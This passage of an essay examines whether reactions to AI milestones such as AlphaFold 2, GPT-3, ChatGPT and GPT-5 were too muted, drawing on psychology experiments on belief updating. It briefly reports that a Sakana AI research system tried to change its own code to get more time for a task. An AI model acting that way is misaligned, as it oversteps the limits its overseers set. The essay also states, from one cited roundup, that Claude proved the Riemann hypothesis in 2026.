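Lupas's laboratory checked whether AlphaFold 2 was cheating by entering as a target a protein whose structure nobody knew, so nobody could have leaked the answer. The laboratory had X-ray data for the protein but no good starting model to help interpret them, and it had spent almost a decade failing to solve the structure. With AlphaFold 2's prediction, it solved the structure in half an hour, Lupas said in Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. This was better evidence than another high score,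 which cheating could also have produced.

The organisers concluded that the results solved the classical protein-folding problem, at least for single proteins. This did not cover how several proteins fit together, how proteins move, or how a chain finds its shape. AlQuraishi agreed. He had not expected such accuracy until the end of the decade, and had doubted that anyone could reach it without simulating the physics. A doctoral student wrote in the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* that they had picked structure prediction as a research topic assuming it needed several more years of work, and now thought they might need to change topic. Even Hassabis called AlphaFold's success surprising in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*.

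Not everyone accepted the result. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (Saplakoglu, 2024) quotes AlQuraishi as saying that "a lot of people were in denial" and reports that some structural biologists grew defensive and claimed AlphaFold 2 was inaccurate. But in the week after the contest, AlQuraishi wrote that the specialists whose work AlphaFold 2 made obsolete were the most united in accepting it, and that reactions were more mixed in more distant fields. Perhaps the denial came mostly from those fields or was brief.

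Specialists had the least to gain from accepting AlphaFold's 2020 result, but they were best placed to judge it. Outsiders wondered on social media whether the program had memorised known structures, or whether the proteins had been easy that year. Specialists knew how hard it was to fool a blind contest, and the assessors found that the 2020 targets were the most difficult yet. Many other biologists accepted the result once DeepMind published the code in mid-2021 and they could test it on their own proteins. Anastassis Perrakis, a structural biologist in the Netherlands, recalls that his group was trying to install it the next day.

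### What the 2018 scores implied

AlQuraishi extrapolated from the 2018 scores. He wrote that if the trend continued, the average on the hardest targets might reach about 85 in two more contests, in 2022, which would solve the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape. But he saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, and he suspected that some people had left the meeting too optimistic. He privately thought that scores above 90 for most proteins would not come until the late 2020s.

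The table compares three simple forecasts that someone could have made in December 2018 from AlphaFold's score of 58. The 2020 figure for AlQuraishi's trend is the midpoint between 58 and 85.

| Assumption | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress returns to its recent average, 10 points a contest | 68 | 78 |
| AlQuraishi's trend continues | about 72 | about 85 |
| The 2018 gain repeats, 18 points a contest | 76 | 94 |
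| Actual result on the hardest targets | about 85 | |

The actual figure comes from the organisers' trend line for the best predictions, so the comparison is approximate. Using the median of 92.4 would be less fair, because it includes easier proteins and makes the forecasts look worse than they were. The boldest forecast was too low by about 9 points, or one year of progress at roughly 18 points per biennial contest. It was also more reasonable than it looks, because scores had already risen by about that much twice in a row. The gain from 2014 to 2016 was about as large as AlphaFold's, and the average was lower only because it included the nearly flat period before 2014.

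The case for caution rests on a stricter score, GDT_HA, which halves each allowed distance. On this measure AlphaFold raised the best average from 27 to 40, again about twice the usual gain. If getting the details right means scoring 80, then at AlphaFold's pace of 13 points a contest it would take about three more contests, until 2024. At the usual pace it would take about six, until 2030. AlQuraishi's guess of the late 2020s is towards the slow end of this range, which suggests a moderate underreaction. He had allowed for the gain in 2018 but assumed that most of the extra speed would disappear.

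He had a reason for this assumption, since a company like DeepMind can enter the field only once. He was also right that further progress would need new ideas. DeepMind's team tried to improve the 2018 method but stopped making progress, so they designed a different system. The old network predicted distances and left the folding to a separate step, whereas the new one learned the whole process from sequence to shape at once (DeepMind 2020; Chemistry World 2020). Extrapolating from scores could not have shown that such a design would work within two years. But outsiders could see that a rich and capable team had won at its first attempt and would probably compete again.

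### Few-shot learning and the case against GPT-3

GPT-3 is a neural network that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from the internet. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which made it more than 100 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. The paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, focused on few-shot learning. In this method, a user writes several solved examples of a task followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern. The user does not retrain the model, so its parameters stay the same.

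The best-known criticism came within days, in a post titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" by nostalgebraist (2020), a machine-learning practitioner and an enthusiastic user of GPT-2. The post argued that GPT-3 only repeated, with bigger numbers, what GPT-2 had shown about much larger language models when few people knew what they could do. It was also unclear what the model learned from the examples. On one set of tests, a single example helped, but adding more made little further difference. For arithmetic, the researchers supplied 50 solved sums, far more than someone who can already add would need to recognise the task. Nostalgebraist was most impressed by an experiment the paper barely discussed, in which GPT-3 read definitions of invented words and used them correctly in new sentences in all six attempts.

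Both sides could cite the paper's results. The paper usually compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned systems, which researchers had retrained on examples of the task being tested. One was BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3.

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Comparison | Better for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks | 71.8 | BERT-Large 69.0; best fine-tuned system 89.0 | Both sides |
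| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | Guessing 50%; BERT-Large 69.6% | Critics |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 86.4% | Previous best 68.0% | Enthusiasts |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% | 13-billion-parameter version, about half | Enthusiasts |
| Adding five-digit numbers | About 9% | | Critics |

GPT-3 scored 71.8 without special training for any of these tasks, while BERT-Large needed separate training for each. This gave people more reason to be impressed if they were asking whether one general system could do many things. Those who wanted the best tool for a known task had less reason, since 71.8 was well below 89.0.

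In the comments, a user called dxu listed several tasks on which performance stayed flat across the small versions of the model and then jumped at the largest, which suggested that still larger versions might master other tasks too. Most of these jumps looked like noise to nostalgebraist, and on many other tasks performance had levelled off well below that of fine-tuned systems. The graphs covered only eight model sizes, with no repeated training runs, which was too little data to show who was right.

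### The scaling hypothesis

The independent writer Gwern took the opposite view in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The hypothesis is that simple neural networks become more intelligent as developers increase their size, data and computing power, and that most abilities that seem to need clever new designs will appear along the way. Gwern had expected the benefits of size to start running out before 100 billion parameters, and took GPT-3 as strong evidence that they had not.

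This argument relied less on test scores than on the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI had fitted a simple formula to models of many sizes:

*loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)*

In the formula, C is the amount of computing used in training, in units of a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 units, which gives a loss of 1.73. Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by about 10%, so a model trained with a thousand times as much computing as GPT-3 would reach about 1.24. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, but the two loss figures use logarithms with different bases. On the same scale, the loss fell by about a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.73. GPT-3's loss was still close to the formula's prediction.

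In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist agreed that the loss would keep falling, perhaps indefinitely, and that a model that predicted text perfectly would need a large share of all human abilities. The disagreement was over how soon those abilities would appear. A lower loss might make models cleverer within a few years, or the interesting abilities might appear only so close to perfect prediction that reaching them would be too expensive. Gwern admitted not knowing which abilities a given fall in loss would bring, and knowing of nobody else who did.

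One commenter on the original post said the paper had made them more confident in two claims. Their confidence that developers could keep scaling up language models rose from about 60% to 90%, and their confidence that some kind of transformative AI was less than five years away rose from about 20% to 30%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 6 and about 1.7. The larger update on the first claim makes sense because the result bore directly on it and only loosely on the second. Two people could therefore draw the same lesson about language models and still disagree about whether GPT-3 was important.

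### What changed once people could try it

Gwern wrote that the GPT-3 paper met with "remarkably little interest from researchers", and later claimed that the consensus had been "disappointing". The claim of a consensus is probably too strong. On LessWrong, nostalgebraist's post calling the paper disappointing drew many downvotes, and its most popular comment was a rebuttal. nostalgebraist had written the post expecting too much hype. But LessWrong's members worry a good deal about AI, so they were an unusual audience, and Gwern may be right about the wider field.

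The mood changed in the summer of 2020, when OpenAI let selected users send text to GPT-3 and see its replies through a service called the API. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Gwern, 2022) describes a turnaround that took about six months. By the end of the year, GPT-3's samples had been impressing people for months, the GPT-3 paper had won a best-paper award, and researchers were saying they had expected it all along. The API also surprised nostalgebraist, who had assumed in a post that nobody would use few-shot prompts for practical work, because a few days spent preparing training data usually gave better results.

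GPT-3 was the same model the paper had described, so its new admirers must have been reacting to something they had not found in the paper. Some of what they saw was real evidence. Gwern observed that nothing in the standard test scores would lead a reader to expect GPT-3's jokes, poems and working computer code. Users could also invent their own tests, which made it harder to suspect the developers of having picked the best examples. But users picked the best examples too, and shared funny poems more readily than failed ones. Someone who formed a view of GPT-3 from social media that summer could easily have overestimated it.

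Rival developers took longer to respond. In late October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern noted that nobody had announced a comparable model with even a tenth of GPT-3's parameters. Five months is a short time to plan, pay for and train such a large model, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that competitors were uninterested. By May 2022 several organisations had built their own versions, and Google and DeepMind had made scaling a priority.

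### Which criticisms held up

Later experiments supported some of the criticism of the paper, including nostalgebraist's doubt that GPT-3 was learning much from its prompts. Tests by a researcher writing as janus suggested that extra examples often helped only by making the task clearer. With a clear enough instruction, they added nothing, and a single example could give worse results than none. This also means that few-shot scores could understate the model's abilities. On the test of word meanings, where GPT-3 had done no better than guessing, a user named Matt Brockman closed half the gap to the fine-tuned systems just by rewording the prompt.

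Later, nostalgebraist stood by most of the post but withdrew its harshest line, which called the GPT-3 paper about the least interesting of its kind one could imagine in 2020. Nostalgebraist had come to think it was worth knowing what happened with a model that large, even if the answer was "nothing especially novel". Nostalgebraist also said they had been too sure that large models were basically like small ones.

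Later models proved the bolder predictions wrong. In the comments, nostalgebraist had expected people always to prefer fine-tuning to prompts. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its next major model, GPT-4, working from prompts, had beaten the best earlier systems, including those trained for a particular test, on six of seven academic tests. Developers now use fine-tuning in another way, to make models follow instructions before release.

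The 2021 essay also predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. By July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result refutes the prediction about reasoning but only partly supports the scaling hypothesis, because developers had also trained these models to work through problems at length and rewarded them for correct answers.

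### ChatGPT

Gwern's own worst forecast, made in May 2022, was that the large technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. On 30 November that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could talk to a language model. It had a million users within five days and, by analysts' estimates, 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Google rushed out a rival chatbot, then merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023.

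ChatGPT is unusually good evidence about the effect of access because its abilities were mostly not new. OpenAI had been selling access to similar instruction-following models since the start of 2022. Gwern describes ChatGPT as a somewhat improved version of these models with a more convenient interface, and thinks nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular it would be. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT specifically for conversation and made it free, but these changes were small compared with the difference in how people responded.

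The reaction to ChatGPT doesn't show that everyone had underreacted before its release. Most of its users had never tried a modern language model, so a few minutes with it gave them enough new evidence to justify a large change of belief. An AI researcher who had used the earlier models learned much less about what the technology could do. Google's managers were somewhere in between. Their own researchers had built comparable models, so the main news for them was that the public wanted such a product and that a competitor had one. A company can respond sensibly to that news without having misjudged the technology beforehand.

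Direct use mattered less for AlphaFold 2, at least among specialists. Most of them accepted the result months before they could run the program, because they already trusted CASP, the contest in which it was tested. Language models had no equivalent test in 2020, and the benchmarks researchers used did not measure much of what users later found impressive.

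## The view that muted reactions are errors of judgement

AlQuraishi's forecast for protein folding, Hut's for Go, and nostalgebraist's for larger language models were all too cautious. Each forecaster had particular reasons, but they may also have made mistakes that are common with any kind of evidence, several of which psychologists have reproduced in the laboratory.

### Slow updating

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how far people revise their estimates in response to new evidence, using problems where the correct estimate can be calculated. A typical experiment used two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and 30% blue, the other 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter chose a bag by tossing a coin and drew chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Participants estimated the probability that it was the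 mostly red bag.

Suppose 12 draws produce eight red chips and four blue. A red chip multiplies the odds on the red bag by 7/3 and a blue chip multiplies them by 3/7, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones:

*odds = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1*

The correct probability was 97%, but most people said about 70%. That answer would be right after a single red chip, so on a logarithmic scale they had made only a quarter of the warranted update. Edwards called this conservatism. *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards 2013, a reprint of a 1968 essay) estimates that it takes two to five observations to move people as far as a single observation should.

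Edwards thought people usually understood each piece of evidence well enough but made mistakes when combining the pieces. Some of his evidence came from a war game described in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966). Students played Pentagon duty officers in an imaginary 1975, reading 60 reports a session from radar, satellites and spies. One group estimated only how many times more likely each report would be if a given war was about to start than if peace was going to last, and a computer multiplied their ratios together. The other groups read the same reports but combined the evidence themselves. On the trend lines Edwards fitted, when the computer's odds were 99 to 1 in favour of war, the other groups' odds were only between 2 to 1 and 5 to 1.

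The war game had no right answer, so the students' ratios for single reports may have been too high and the cautious totals closer to the truth. Even so, people's totals were far lower than those a computer calculated from judgements like these. News about AI arrives in much the same way as the students' reports. One program proves some theorems, another wins at a board game a few years later, and each result is open to argument. Someone could judge each result fairly and still greatly underestimate the field's prospects.

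One objection is that the participants may have been right to hold back. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, point out that in the classic experiments the draws were often not random, because the experimenter could tell the colours apart by touch. A participant who suspected as much should have moved less than the textbook answer. Distrust has a large effect on the earlier example of a demonstration with a likelihood ratio of 4 (40% against 10%). Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the announcement is hype, which would appear half the time whether or not the capability is coming. The likelihood ratio becomes

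*(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 2.3*

instead of 4. Anyone reading a company's account of its own product can reasonably make this kind of allowance. It is a much poorer excuse for doubting AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a blind contest that other people ran.

### Weak and strong evidence

Edwards's experiments nearly always used fairly strong evidence. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found that the shortfall shrank as each chip became less informative, an early hint that the strength of the evidence mattered. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) showed that people overreact when the evidence is weak enough.

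In Augenblick and colleagues' main experiment, 500 people saw one card from one of two decks. The green deck held more spades than diamonds, the purple deck held more diamonds than spades, and the researchers varied the size of the imbalance. Almost everyone shifted their beliefs toward the deck that the card favored. They shifted too little when the card was strong evidence, and treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. The researchers suggest that people can tell which conclusion a piece of evidence supports but are unsure how much it should count, so they treat all evidence as moderately strong.

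An earlier version of the work, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), fitted a formula to the results:

*perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76*

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The table applies the formula to an observer who starts at 10%, as in the earlier example.

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Warranted belief | Predicted belief |
|---|---|---|---|
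| 1.1 | 1.16 | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 31% | 26% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 37% |
| 100 | 17 | 92% | 65% |

If people react to AI news as they do to playing cards, they should overreact to small benchmark gains and clever video clips, and underreact to the rare result that ought to change their minds. The reaction when Samuel's checkers program beat Robert Nealey fits this prediction, because the win was weak evidence that impressed many people. But the prediction is usually hard to check, because that requires knowing how strong the evidence from a demonstration was, which is usually what people disagree about.

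The pattern also appears outside card games. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win as an imaginary game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket says little about the result, and underreacted in the fourth. Prices in betting markets on real games and for options on the American stock market behaved similarly, moving too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. By analogy, opinion about human-level AI would move too much on weak evidence while such AI seems distant, and too little when it is near and the news is most informative.

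The analogy is weakest where people disagree about what the news implies. The theory assumes that people can easily tell which conclusion news supports, as they can with a basket, which always helps the team that scores it. But a computer's victory at chess might mean that machines are getting closer to human intelligence or that chess was never a good test of it.

### Misjudging growth

When something doubles every few months, people who extend the series by eye tend to draw a nearly straight line. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a study in which people estimated the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days up to 21 March 2020. The average guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last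 two, and understated the growth over the period by about 46%.

Larger errors are easy to produce. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, one question concerned a disease growing at 26% a day. The correct answer was about a million cases, but the median guess was 15,000, and nine people in ten were biased. When the researchers described the same growth as a doubling every three days, the median rose to 256,000 and the share of biased people fell to two thirds. The size of the error evidently depends a good deal on how the numbers are presented. Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that the error also shrank considerably when people saw a falling series instead of a rising one.

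Education only partly protects people from underestimating exponential growth. According to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, people with advanced training in mathematics do it too. Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it either. In the experiment behind *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of participants expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, then underestimated it themselves.

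*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another example of people failing to understand exponential growth. It relies on a measure from the evaluation group METR of the longest tasks, by the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system can complete at least half the time. In March 2025 METR put the figure for the best model at about an hour and the doubling time at about seven months. Someone who assumed linear growth would have seen a gain of half an hour over the previous seven months and expected about two and a half hours by December 2026. Three more doublings would make it eight hours. AI agents now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so the linear forecast would have been too low.

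But a linear forecast is an error only if growth is exponential and stays so. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that growth had already stopped speeding up. Progress during the rest of the year is evidence against that conclusion, but their broader criticism, that forecasts of continued exponential growth are fragile, is harder to dismiss. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* relies heavily on one curve when it extends the trend to 2030 and arrives at systems "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4". It also treats a task that is 5,000 times longer as requiring 5,000 times the ability, though it acknowledges that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks.

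Exponential growth bias can't explain every low forecast, either. AlQuraishi expected progress in protein folding to slow down, and a straight line through the latest scores would have been a more accurate forecast.

A related habit is to judge a system by what it gets wrong today. In 2022 people mocked image generators for drawing hands with six fingers, and a year later the best ones mostly drew hands correctly. Lee Sedol similarly judged AlphaGo by its games from five months earlier. In his 2017 essay on fire alarms, Yudkowsky argued that experts may be especially prone to this. Researchers at the edge of a field spend their days on whatever is still hard, so their work feels equally difficult every year, however fast the field is moving. He suspected that when they say human-level AI is decades away, they are reporting how long it would take with their present tools.

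He also described a panel of prominent researchers who had just agreed that such AI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years, and after a silence he got two tentative answers. This is one man's account of one event, and it is often sensible to hesitate before making a firm prediction in public. But if the panel could not say what was impossible in two years, it is hard to see what their confidence about the next few decades was based on.

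Flaws have also sometimes been a better guide than the rate of improvement. Driverless cars improved quickly in the mid-2010s, and several companies promised to have them in general use by about 2020. The remaining errors, in rare and confusing situations, took much longer to fix than the early ones. I would want to know why a flaw exists before deciding how much it matters.

### Moving the standard

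In her history of the field, written in the late 1970s, McCorduck complained that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, critics replied that it wasn't thinking, a pattern known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had made the same point around 1970, and Douglas Hofstadter popularised it in 1979 as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet".

In 1961, for example, James Slagle's program SAINT solved 84 of the 86 calculus integration problems he gave it, many of them from MIT examinations. At the time this looked like the work of a bright student. Software that does this is now an ordinary tool, and hardly anyone thinks of it as intelligent.

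Hofstadter is a better example because he had stated his view in advance. In 1979 he predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored and prefer to talk about poetry. When Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, he told *The New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought."

The Turing test is the most recent case. For decades it was the best-known standard for machine intelligence. A judge exchanges messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, as the human 73% of the time. The result caused little stir. Some of the people who were unimpressed had a good defence, though. Philosophers had been criticising the test for decades before any machine came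 close to passing, and someone who repeats an objection from 1980 isn't moving the standard after the fact.

Hofstadter's change of mind was also reasonable. A program can succeed at a task because AI has become more general or because the task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky argues that the second explanation will usually be the right one for the first impressive successes, because they come on the tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

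Suppose an observer in 1990 gives a 10% chance that machines are close to general intelligence, and an independent 50% chance that brute calculation is enough to win at chess. A computer will become champion if, and only if, at least one of these is true. The chance of that is 55%, so after the victory the probability that machines are close to general intelligence rises from 10% to 10/55, or about 18%. The observer then reads how the program works and learns that brute calculation was enough. The probability returns to 10%, because the victory would have happened whether or not machines were close to general intelligence. The observer may seem to shrug at a historic result without having made any error of judgement.

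The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion about AlphaGo. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind had applied fairly general methods to Go, so people who read about those methods should have kept most of their update. People who reacted equally mildly to both victories were probably wrong about at least one of them.

A better argument that the AI effect is a bias rests on the whole series of results. Someone who says "that task was easier than I thought" about calculus, chess, Go and conversation has been surprised in the same direction four times. A person with sound expectations shouldn't be able to predict which way their next correction will go. By the fourth surprise, they ought to suspect that the tasks still on their list are also easier than they think.

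### Waiting for others

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth did when they sat with two actors told to ignore it.

The researchers also tested eight groups of three ordinary students. If each of the three had been as likely to act as a person alone, the chance of at least one report would have been

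*1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%*

Someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups (38%). The samples are small, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. Each student was trying to look calm while checking how the other two were reacting, so each saw two people who looked calm.

Yudkowsky built his argument about AI on this experiment. He argued that people hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear, but he thought nothing would ever do the same for advanced AI. He expected each new result to be like the smoke under the door, and respectable people to explain it away. Leading researchers had said that certain signs would convince them, such as seeing how to build human-level AI with the tools they had. He argued that these signs would come only when human-level AI was nearly finished or already existed. He concluded that anyone who waits until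 it is safe to show concern will wait too long.

Afterwards, though, most of the students who hadn't reported the smoke told the experimenters they had decided it wasn't a fire. They took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. If they meant it, being in a group had changed their beliefs as well as their willingness to act. That would make the effect harder to correct, because people who have convinced themselves there is no fire need new evidence, not just permission to leave.

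Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in a 2021 essay, "Beyond fire alarms". She agreed that groups can get stuck in this way but thought the fire alarm was a misleading picture of how they get unstuck. People deal with plenty of dangers that have no alarm, and many ordinary things can reduce the fear of embarrassment without removing it, such as a respected person speaking first or a public argument that makes the subject normal to talk about. On this account, it makes more sense to look for ways to make concern easier to express than to wait for an alarm or give up hope of one.

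Events since then have mostly supported Grace's view. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After that, nobody needed to feel eccentric for raising it. The experiment is also a poor model of a debate that goes on for years. Latané and Darley's students were strangers who had about six minutes and did not know what the others were thinking, whereas AI researchers have had plenty of time to ask each other. But Yudkowsky can fairly answer that the companies whose leaders signed the statement went on building larger models.

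### False alarms and disappointing releases

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Many people ridiculed him, and Google fired him. *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is named after him. It argues that every alarm about AI is first raised too early, by the most easily alarmed person, and that others rightly dismiss it but then learn to ignore the worry, even once the technology has improved enough to make it reasonable.

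The supplement gives two examples of warnings that people dismissed: Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, and a research system from Sakana AI tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. The supplement accepts that these systems weren't dangerous and that nobody knows whether they were doing more than playing a part, but it raises the concern that researchers got used to such behaviour.

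Nobody seems to have tested for the Lemoine effect in reactions to AI warnings, but there is evidence from tornado warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with between 12% and 29% more deaths. It is a reasonable guess that people learn to discount warnings about AI as well.

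People are right to trust a source less after it has been wrong, but mistaken to extend that doubt to a different person with better evidence about a different system. The stronger claim, that an early alarm more or less ends discussion of a subject, has not held up even for Lemoine's own topic. Anthropic started a research programme on the possible welfare of its models in 2025, less than three years after he lost his job.

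OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after a long build-up, and many users were disappointed. A fault in the system that chose between versions of the model made it seem less capable on the first day, and people were angry at losing an older model they liked. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote within days that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Yet METR estimated that GPT-5 could handle tasks of about two and a quarter hours, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's best model from that April, which put progress on trend or slightly ahead of it.

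People were disappointed with GPT-5 partly because of what they compared it with. It was a large advance on GPT-4, but OpenAI had released much of that advance in stages over the previous year, in models that reasoned at length before answering. Those models had impressed the public less than ChatGPT had, perhaps because the improvement was noticeable only on hard technical problems.

Some people concerned about AI risk conclude that a poor release lowers concern more than a good one raises it. This asymmetry, if it exists, need not be irrational, because failure is more informative than success when people expect success. For example, an observer might be 50% sure that progress is fast, and expect 95% of major releases to impress if it is fast and 70% if it is slow. An impressive release would then raise the observer's confidence that progress is fast only to 58%, because it was likely either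 way, while a disappointing one would cut it to 14%.

Many people made a different error with GPT-5, judging its capabilities by its clumsy launch when better measurements were available. People also don't always react more strongly to disappointing releases than to impressive ones, since ChatGPT raised concern far more than any disappointing release has lowered it.

### What would count against this view

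Most of these experiments tested students or members of the public on unfamiliar problems for small rewards, so experts might do better. Augenblick and colleagues report that people with more practice made smaller errors in both directions in the card experiments. But the pattern still appears in the options market, where professional traders have their own money at stake. Practice also helps most when people quickly find out whether they were right, and someone judging a new kind of AI system may not find out for years.

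A more serious problem is that underreaction is not the general rule. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) summarises two bodies of research. In one, people mostly underreact when they infer which of several states the world is in, as with Edwards's bags, and in the other they mostly overreact when they forecast economic figures. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) reports both errors in a single experiment, where participants revised their beliefs too little when they judged the underlying state and too much when they used the same information to predict what would come next.

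People make both kinds of judgement when they see a demonstration of AI. They judge whether the method is fundamentally sound, which is a question about the state of the world, and they forecast when it will produce human-level AI. The same researcher might be too slow to accept the method and still expect human-level AI too soon. More detailed research does not settle which error to expect. According to Bastianello and Imas, people underreact more when a series is persistent, as AI progress has been, but overreact more when they forecast far ahead. The model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts overreaction in complex environments with noisy evidence, and AI research fits that description fairly well.

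There are so many biases to choose from that any reaction is easy to explain after the event. Conservatism or the AI effect can explain a muted reaction, and overreaction to a weak signal can explain panic. The view is therefore of little value unless its proponents can predict which results people will underrate. One test would be to ask researchers how much a specific result would change their views, as Tetlock did with sceptics about AI risk, and then check whether their views changed that much when the result came. If they usually did, slow updating and shifting standards would be poor explanations of the apparent indifference.

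It would also count against the view if forecasts of AI progress turned out to be too high about as often as too low. Bellman's ten-year forecast for checkers and the promises about driverless cars were both too optimistic, and a list of muted reactions would leave them out.

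## The view that muted reactions were mostly reasonable

Defenders of muted reactions accept that the famous demonstrations were real achievements, but argue that enthusiasts kept expecting too much to follow from them. They can point to many cases. For example, anyone who ignored the leaders of AI in 1958 would have made better plans for the next thirty years than someone who believed them. An ordinary observer who heard about a new result therefore did well to assume that it would change less, and more slowly, than its makers hoped.

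### Predictions that came true late

In a speech in November 1957, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. He and Newell published them early in 1958.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 30 years late |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, 29 years late |
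| A computer will write music that critics find aesthetically valuable | Arguable; in 1997 an audience in Oregon took a piece by David Cope's program for real Bach |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Has not happened |

The date for the theorem depends on which theorems count as important. The Robbins conjecture interested mainly specialists, and a person had stated it decades earlier. A strict judge might have waited until November 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026).

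Simon and Newell largely predicted correctly what computers would do, but their timing was badly wrong, and timing was what mattered to someone choosing a career or a research budget in 1958.

The press did worse with the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented to reporters in July 1958. It was then a program running on an IBM 704, and after about 50 trials it had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the US Navy, which was paying for the work, expected the machine to eventually walk, talk, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". The Navy hoped to have a version that could read and write in about a year.

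A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. When the answer is wrong, a rule adjusts the weights. But some easy tasks are impossible for such a device, whatever its weights. Suppose it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. With weights a and b and threshold t, it needs

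*a > t, b > t, a + b ≤ t and 0 ≤ t*

The first two conditions mean that a + b is greater than 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so a + b is greater than t, which contradicts the third condition. Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and funding for neural networks soon mostly disappeared.

A reader who dismissed the newspaper story was right about the next few decades. But it also predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and translate speech, and neural networks with many layers now do both. These networks are also the basis of AlphaGo and GPT-3. So an overreaction in 1958 was followed by what looks like an underreaction after 1969, when most researchers abandoned the whole approach because its simplest version had failed.

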